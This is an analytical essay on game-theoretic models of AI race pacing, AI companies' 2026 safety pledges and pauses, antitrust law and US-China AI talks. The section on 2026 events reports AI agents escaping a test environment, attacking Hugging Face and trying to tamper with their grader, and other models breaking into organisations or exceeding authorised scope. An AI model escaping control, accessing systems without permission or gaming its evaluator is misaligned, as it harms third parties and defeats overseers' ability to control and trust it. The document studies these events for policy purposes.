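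A higher hazard favours pacing because it lowers the value of racing without changing the value of pacing. Patience also favours pacing when the hazard grows during the race, because the danger is greatest in the later years and patient firms give those years more weight. If the hazard is constant, the cutoffs do not depend on r, so patience has no effect on them.

In the opening section's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the grim trigger worked only if the players were patient, because a cheat had a full year's advantage before its rival could respond. Here the rival responds immediately, so a cheat gets no head start, and patience isn't needed to deter it.

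The threat of future racing can support pacing for a much wider range of profit functions, provided that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. The threat is then credible, because a firm's best response to a rival that races is to race too. Under this condition, permanent pacing is stable exactly when both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing at every capability level they will pass through, starting from today's. If either firm would prefer joint racing at some later level, permanent pacing is already unstable now.

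Under the pacing strategy, if one firm breaks away, the other races only until it has caught up, much as in tit-for-tat, and both can then return to the threshold. In the basic model, pacing is stable under the same condition as the grim trigger, but it does not require permanent punishment.

Firms can also cooperate in unsafe ways. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that when r + λ is less than α, some agreements in the middle region give both firms more than pacing does. The firms take turns racing while the other waits, and each accepts the danger of its rival's turn in exchange for its own. The condition fails in the main example, where r is 3 and α is 2, but it holds if r is 1.2 and the hazard λ is 0.7. Very patient firms might therefore agree on something more profitable and more dangerous than pacing, so a pact between firms is not in itself evidence of safety.

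### How long a rival can hide its progress

Companies often use models internally before releasing them. The paper therefore assumes that a new model stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, and earns profits and creates danger only once the firm deploys it. In one example, the hazard is a constant 0.9 and one of two pacing firms secretly starts to race. The models that firm has already built determine its profits for the next L units of time, so the comparison between racing and pacing starts when its first faster model comes out.

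From that date, the rival's products keep improving at the old pace for another L, because its own faster models also take that long to reach the market. The cheat's profits grow at α − βg = 1.5 during this time. Discounting takes away 3 and the hazard 0.9, so their value shrinks at a rate of 2.4, and this stage is worth

(1 − e^(−2.4L)) / 2.4.

Afterwards both firms' deployed models improve at full speed. The cheat's profits grow at only 1, so their value shrinks at 2.9. But the cheat keeps a lead of (1 − g)L = 0.5L for as long as the race lasts, which multiplies its profits by e^(0.5L). This stage is worth

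e^(0.5L) × e^(−2.9L) / 2.9 = e^(−2.4L) / 2.9.

Adding the two stages gives the value of cheating:

1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × e^(−2.4L).

With no lag, the value of cheating is 1/2.9 = 0.345, the same as in an open race. With a very long lag, it approaches 0.417, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. Pacing is worth 0.4, so cheating and pacing are equally valuable when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, which gives L ≈ 0.61. A longer lag makes cheating worthwhile. At that threshold, the cheat gains a permanent lead of about 0.3, which raises its profits about 36 percent above what it would earn against an equal rival.

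The same calculation for other hazards shows how quickly the tolerable lag changes.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Patience now matters even with a constant hazard. At a hazard of 0.9, the tolerable lag is 0.98 when r is 2, 0.61 when r is 3, and 0.44 when r is 4. Above a hazard of 1, hiding doesn't matter, because a firm does worse by racing beside a pacing rival even if it is never caught. Shortening the lag through openness lets two firms pace but doesn't ensure that they will, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

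These figures are illustrative and cannot be read as months or years. If firms discount at 10 percent a year, an r of 3 makes one unit of time equal to 30 years, and the tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.9 is 18 years. But profits in a joint race would then grow by only about 3 percent a year. If profits doubled every year, a unit would be about 17 months and the lag about 10 or 11 months, but the firms would have to discount the future at more than 200 percent a year. The value of a race is finite only if r is larger than α − β, so the model fits poorly with an industry whose profits grow faster than investors discount them.

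The result also assumes that hidden models are harmless until release, but a model could escape from a company's own computers before then. If internal models carried the same hazard from the start, a firm that cheated would run the risk for the whole lag before earning anything. A rough recalculation with the same numbers suggests that secret racing would then not benefit the firm at any lag. Hidden work would be more dangerous to everyone, but a firm that understood the danger would be less tempted to do it.

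*Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to evaluators inside the company. The argument applies only in the middle region. When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, a firm would race even if it could watch its rival's laboratory in real time.

### Where the assumptions matter

Real races have more than two firms. Suppose the leader in the earlier example needed two rivals to join it instead of one, with the same payoffs, and the rivals decided independently. Each would have to be at least 41 percent likely to join, compared with 17 percent for a single rival. Gan also finds that adding firms gives each firm more reason to race, as long as the industry's total hazard at a given level of research doesn't depend on the number of firms. A two-firm model also cannot show the critical number of firms that Bueno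 de Mesquita and colleagues identify.

The assumption that safety advances at a fixed rate could be wrong in either direction. Safety researchers may need access to the most capable systems, in which case slowing down would also slow their work. With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing would stop being worthwhile if it cut the speed of safety from 0.5 to below 0.1. Safety also depends on how much the firms spend on it, and each may hope the other will pay.

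Gan's model lets safety knowledge grow with both time and effort. In its illustrative calibration, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on the computing power they use for capability research stretches this to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4 percent. Requiring each company to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, without limiting its speed, cuts the risk only to 54 percent. Slowing down therefore reduces risk more than shifting computing power to safety in this calibration, which supports the focus on speed in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at half its normal rate even without dedicated computing power, which favours delay.

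Both firms also know the hazard and where the threshold is. If instead one firm believes the hazard is 0.4 when it is actually 0.9, that firm prefers a joint race to joint pacing, so the threat of a race can't deter it. The other firm, even though it estimates the hazard correctly, then does better by racing too than by pacing alone. One firm's mistake is therefore enough to start a race that would end badly for both. Since no disaster has happened yet, the firms have no direct record to check their estimates against.

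Finally, the firms lose only their own profits in a disaster. The paper notes that concern for other losses would make pacing easier to sustain, so its lower cutoff is too pessimistic for a company that cares about the public. For a government, the cutoff is far too permissive. At a hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 to the firms and pacing is worth 0.4, so they race for a gain of about 4 percent and accept a catastrophe that the public would suffer too. A binding speed limit or liability for some of the wider harm could change their choice, but greater trust between the companies would not.

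### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), written two months before the pacing paper, Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that can only race or stop for good. Their model has no safety threshold to wait for. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

Permanence helps when each firm sees immediately whether the other has stopped. Once the technology is dangerous enough, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will notice and would gain too little from going on alone. In a simple version of the model, where a firm's profits again rise by α with its own progress and fall by β with its rival's, both firms stop when the hazard reaches α. If they could set a joint limit, they would stop earlier, at α − β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, they stop at a hazard of 0.5 when they compete, twice the 0.25 they would choose together.

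Even this may not happen if a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that the news arrives after a random delay. In their example, the hazard is 1, r is 0.1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium if the average delay is more than 15 units of time. If the delay is shorter, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, though each would prefer the other to stop first.

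The tolerable delay is as long as 15, even though disaster arrives after one unit of racing on average, because a joint stop is worth far more than a race. Per unit of current profit, a joint stop is worth 10 and a race about 1.2, so a firm gains by stopping first even if its rival will probably cause a disaster before learning that it has stopped. The delay of 15 is not comparable with the lag of 0.61, because the two examples use different units and the figures mark different thresholds. The longest lag at which pacing is possible is 0.61, while endless racing becomes possible at delays beyond 15.

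Distrust undermines pacing more than delay does. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic that never stops. In the same example, with an average delay of 2, if a firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17 percent, two rational firms will probably stop, and the chance that they race forever shrinks as trust grows. These thresholds are low for the same reason that the tolerable delay is long, and a smaller reward for stopping would raise them.

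More openness can make this problem worse. If two firms plan to stop on the same day, each may prefer to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. When news travels faster, a firm loses less by waiting, so both wait and neither stops. At a trust level of about 8 percent, stopping together is an equilibrium if the average delay in news is longer than about 2.3 units of time, but not if it is between about 0.6 and 2.3. Below 0.6, news travels fast enough for a firm to stop first and expect a rational rival to follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore break a working arrangement, and a larger one would restore cooperation. The problem resembles free-riding on a rival's experiments, since each firm wants the other to take the risk that produces the information.

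A higher risk makes firms more careful only if they believe that slowing down can still remove it. The two papers treat danger after a halt differently. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a paused system above the threshold remains dangerous only until safety catches up. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a case in which the danger never goes away. A firm then compares its gain from advancing with the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of r and the current hazard. Suppose that r is 0.1 and each step raises the hazard by 0.05. At a hazard of 0.1, this ratio is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, so a firm that gains 0.2 from the step would stop. At a hazard of 0.4, the ratio is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the same firm would continue because it has less of a future to protect.

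## What AI companies promised and did in 2026

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models make no promises and race unless slowing down benefits them. Real AI companies have publicly promised restraint, and events in 2026 tested several of those promises.

The oldest promise came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2023 it promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained this promise. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic originally wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

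Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise and added an appendix on competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened, so it gave up the promise before a race had forced it to choose.

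Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard this change as a broken commitment, and asks why any other company should make commitments if Anthropic can't.

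### Clauses that depend on rivals

The appendix on competitors contains three commitments. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
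- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay development until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to pause if it is in a close race with a rival that is careless or whose safety work it cannot judge. In those cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

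The second commitment also requires a lot of evidence. Suppose each of four such competitors independently has an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard. The chance that all four meet it is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. If every company adopted this commitment, they would be in an assurance game with two stable outcomes. Either all of them would have strong safeguards and have to keep them, or none would and no company would have to go first.

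OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a more direct exception, which let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

Anthropic can also defend a decision to go ahead by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' systems pose anyway. It calls this argument a marginal risk analysis. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve the decision. Anthropic must also report how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

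Such exceptions can make sense for each company but leave the public in danger when every company uses them. Suppose four companies offer models that could each help someone build a weapon, and an attacker needs only one. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another, and the company has given up revenue without making anyone safer. Each company can correctly make this argument as long as the others keep offering their models. Four accurate marginal risk analyses would therefore leave all four models available, even though withdrawing them all would remove the danger.

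The argument works less well for accidents. If each company's AI agents independently had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be about 18.5 percent with four companies and 14.3 percent with three. A company could therefore remove most of its own share of the risk by stopping alone.

Another argument for exceptions is that a company that stops alone only gives its rivals the lead. But in the main example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader lost little by slowing down alone, so a company could instead pledge to pause until a rival catches up. Anthropic's first commitment has this form, but applies only when the company has clear evidence that its lead is safe for now.

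### The July letter and the summer pauses

By June, Anthropic had made a broader offer. Lawfare reports that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers also did so "in a verifiable manner". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, dismisses this as a pledge Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they warned that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. In their view, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately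 pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026).

The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed about what should follow. A Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter shows that people at rival companies saw the same problem, but it did not commit any company to act.

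The first big test came that month, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed environment where the company was measuring how well they could exploit software flaws. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and agents also tried to tamper with the system that graded them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI then paused some training, slowed development more broadly and paused work on its next model, Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that the pause in training its latest models for deployment lasted two weeks. It began releasing Astra in early September.

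Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses were responses to the companies' own problems, not offers to rivals. OpenAI would have had reason to stop even without competitors, because its agents had escaped its control. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the breach forced the company to pause. A company whose agents break into other firms' computers may also face lawsuits and lose customers. It can end such a pause once it fixes the problem, whatever its rivals do, whereas a reciprocal pause lasts only as long as the others keep to it. Rivals could therefore infer from OpenAI's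 pause that it feared this particular failure, but not whether it would hold back a system it considered safe in return for their restraint.

Governments caused some of the year's other delays, so those delays are not evidence that companies will restrain themselves. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

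### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He was worried by the Hugging Face attack and by recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

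Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei considered it the key to verifying any promise about pace, because evaluators could watch how a company trained its models as well as test the finished ones.

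Altman agreed the industry needed to pace itself and promised OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the essay and linked it to his proposal for a standards body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reports that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

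This agreement was narrower than it looked. Altman matched the promise about evaluators, which lets outsiders see how fast a company is moving but doesn't limit its speed. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In the pacing model, withholding them would give a company more time to race in secret.

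At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, so this too was a decision about OpenAI's own product. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

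### From October to December

Companies kept releasing products. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists launches by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the first days of October alone. These launches are weak evidence of bad faith, since a cheaper model or a new interface may not advance the most capable systems. Releases of more powerful models matter more. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to Anthropic. Google broke no promise, because Hassabis had endorsed the essay without committing Google to a slower pace.

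*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) called for laws to govern the pace of AI and described steps Anthropic had taken alone. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January. He called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

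The delay looks smaller given how fast Anthropic was moving. A few weeks earlier, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At double speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it previously made in 92 weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and compliance but continued smaller-scale research during the delay.

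Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using each newly trained frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei wants a law that extends the wait to between 60 and 90 days. If a company trained such a model every six months, a 14-day wait would leave its newest model available for capabilities research 92 percent of the time, and a 90-day wait about half the time, so Anthropic's own rule is mostly a trial of the method.

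Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can see when the work resumes. But it also notes that Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, had disclosed a delay of more than a month. Investors did not obviously punish the company. Its shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the essay, though some funds had to buy the stock because an index was adding it that day.

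Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this evaluation work. It also reports that a co-founder of one of the funders of METR, an AI evaluation group, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

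Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the November essay by proposing a limit on how far AI could surpass humans. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, so OpenAI and a rival could each claim to be within the limit and neither could check the other's claim. According to UA.News, OpenAI did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

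Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that every relevant party joined. If he would, the obstacle is feasibility, and better verification could help bring one about. If he would reject even that, a full pause is a case of deadlock, and verification could at most support a slower pace.

| Promise or action | Did it depend on rivals? | What did it cost? | Who could check it? | What happened when tested? |
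|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause without safeguards | No | No known pause | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic dropped it in February |
| Anthropic's competitor commitments | Yes | Nothing known so far | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases | No known test |
| Anthropic's offer to pause if rivals did | Yes | Nothing | Nobody yet | Rivals did not meet the condition |
| OpenAI's summer pause | No | Two weeks of some training | OpenAI | Training resumed, and Astra came out in September |
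| Anthropic's summer pause | No | Several weeks of riskier training | Anthropic | Anthropic kept later releases coming |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic's promise did not; OpenAI's followed it | Fees, staff time and some secrecy | The evaluators | Work began, with less access than promised, according to thezvi |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | No | A planned release | OpenAI | The model had failed internal tests |
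| White House accord | Six firms signed together | Little so far | Outside auditors | No known test |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day rule | No | At least six weeks of pretraining | Mainly Anthropic | The delay was still in force in early December |

Promises that depended on rivals' actions have required little or no sacrifice, because no company is known to have met their conditions. Each pause that did require a sacrifice was made by one company acting alone, and usually only that company could confirm it. A rival could not safely base its own restraint on these promises or pauses. Embedded evaluators could change this if they had enough access and could tell other companies what they found.

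### Competition law

Even companies that wanted a reciprocal slowdown would face legal risks if they agreed to one. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow AI development could look like an agreement between competitors to limit output or innovation, and that existing protections for joint research only partly cover such a pact. In *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) interprets Amodei's September essay as a request for an antitrust waiver.

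Within days of the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports their claim that the companies had made an illegal deal that would slow improvements to paid AI subscriptions. Even if a lawsuit like this fails, it could discourage companies from publicly welcoming each other's restraint.

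Officials have been unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety.

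Kanter is right about many ordinary safeguards, since a company can test its own model without consulting anyone. His argument is weaker when the danger depends on how fast the whole industry moves, because a company in that prisoner's dilemma cannot get the benefits of joint restraint by making its own product safer.

A 2014 government statement on cybersecurity suggests that antitrust law usually lets companies share technical information about threats, but it does not settle whether they can agree on the pace of development or on release dates. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement, and Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust division, has offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern. A detailed request for such a review would be good evidence that a company wants a joint limit and that the law is preventing one.

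Federal approval might not be enough. The federal agencies withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia oppose exceptions for particular industries. They want to judge each agreement on its facts, which leaves companies less certain beforehand whether an agreement will be allowed.

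Competition law does not prevent a company from slowing down alone, and companies would not need a private agreement if a law limited every company's speed. Competition law therefore obstructs reciprocal private deals much more than the unilateral steps and legislation that Amodei now emphasises.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Smaller companies fear that a slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that the institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that a freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst of the AI company Cohere raised a similar objection to companies privately coordinating a slowdown.

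The objection is sound if every company has to stop where it is. A limit on only the most capable models would have the opposite effect, because followers could keep advancing until they reached the limit.

Complying can also be expensive. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture averages $200 million a year, which few start-ups could afford. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but a small company with a very dangerous model would still need careful checks. Governments could pay for those checks or charge companies according to their size.

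Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown. He does not want the industry to regulate itself. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of its leading lobbyists promised to revise it. In response to the charge of regulatory capture, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that companies usually win favourable rules slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate over AI is public. But the best-funded companies could still write the details of the rules.

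A slowdown that favoured the leading companies might still make AI safer. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the danger rises with the number of competing firms, so rules that drove some firms out could lower the risk of a catastrophe while giving the survivors more power over prices. Whether that trade-off was worthwhile would not depend on Amodei's sincerity, since the public would bear both the higher prices and most of the remaining risk.

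## The US-China talks of 2026

Amodei's third step was for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, since no American law or company pledge binds a Chinese developer. Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in May, September and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold talks about AI's dangers and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they set no limit on how fast either country develops it.

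### What the two governments agreed

At the first meeting, in Beijing, the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that two days after the fact sheet was published, the Chinese foreign ministry said the presidents had also agreed to hold government talks on AI.

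The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the talks to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Agreement on this seemed promising because both governments feared misuse by terrorists and criminals, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Even so, Quartz (2026) reports that although Bessent had expected meetings to begin within four to eight weeks, the two sides still had no date, place or list of participants in July.

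Xi visited Washington in late September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical official statements from both capitals. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange by or in November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement uses "AI". Any working agreement would have to define which systems it covers, because most AI is not superintelligence in the usual sense.

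These were announcements of future work, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Trump also ruled out a slowdown, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more and did not want to open up the technology to China.

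According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to next exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This exchange would be useful, but it was only an expectation, and it included no duty to delay a model that failed a test.

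Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi also called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account presents this as Xi's view rather than a joint commitment. It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI dialogue promised for November.

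Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview the next day, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both statements.

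Only the narrower version would let a person approve an operation and leave AI to choose every target within it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains either version. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

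Even a clear rule might achieve little in a fast-moving war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on its recommendations. Officers who have ten seconds to approve a strike have hardly any control over the decision, even though they take part in it.

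As of early December, the two presidents expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Greek news site Dnews.

### A channel without published rules

The incident channel had shown no public sign of operating by early December. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a notification mechanism, but that its scope and operation were still unclear. No published rule requires a government or company to report anything through it.

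Experts who spoke to VOA before the November meeting disagreed about what such a rule should cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the incident would meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

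Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said the leaders of both countries should learn quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems. That would require officials who can tell within hours what a system has done.

The governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of. Triolo said each would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other country. They would probably also need technical staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

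### Why it is easier to warn than to hold back

A country can gain by reporting an accident even if its rival never reports its own. Suppose an American AI agent escapes during a test and shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers. China may mistake this for an attack and retaliate, starting a conflict in which each country loses 50 units. The chance of retaliation is 10 percent if the United States keeps quiet and 2 percent if it warns China promptly, so a warning reduces the expected American loss by 0.08 × 50 = 4. If admitting the accident causes a loss of 1 through embarrassment and revealed secrets, the United States still gains 3 on average by giving the warning.

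Limiting development means giving up a possible lead, so a limit may need inspections and penalties that a warning does not. Chinese analysts also see a danger of misunderstanding. Remarks published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warn that, because major powers mistrust each other, one could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

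But this argument covers only some accidents. An incident report may reveal what a system can do, how it escaped and which defences failed. If these secrets were worth 5 in the example, the United States would keep quiet. If the agent had escaped inside an American laboratory and harmed nobody abroad, a warning would give away secrets without averting any retaliation. Such near misses may be the best evidence of how dangerous the technology is. Each country would like to hear about the other's near misses but has little reason to report its own, much like the developers who wait for a rival to pay for safety experiments.

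The country that receives a warning must also believe it, since a deliberate attacker could claim that its attack was an accident. An early warning is more convincing than a late one because it gives up surprise. Suppose China thinks that one in five intrusions of this kind is deliberate. Suppose it also expects the United States to give early warning of 80 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of deliberate attacks. After an early warning, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to

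(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 1.5 percent.

If no warning comes, the chance rises to

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 54 percent.

A trusted channel would therefore make silence more suspicious. This is a problem because a developer may not know what its own agents have done. OpenAI's technical report dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, the American government could have had nothing to report for a week, and China might have taken its silence as a sign of guilt. The channel would be safer if the victim could ask questions through it, and if a government could say that it was still investigating.

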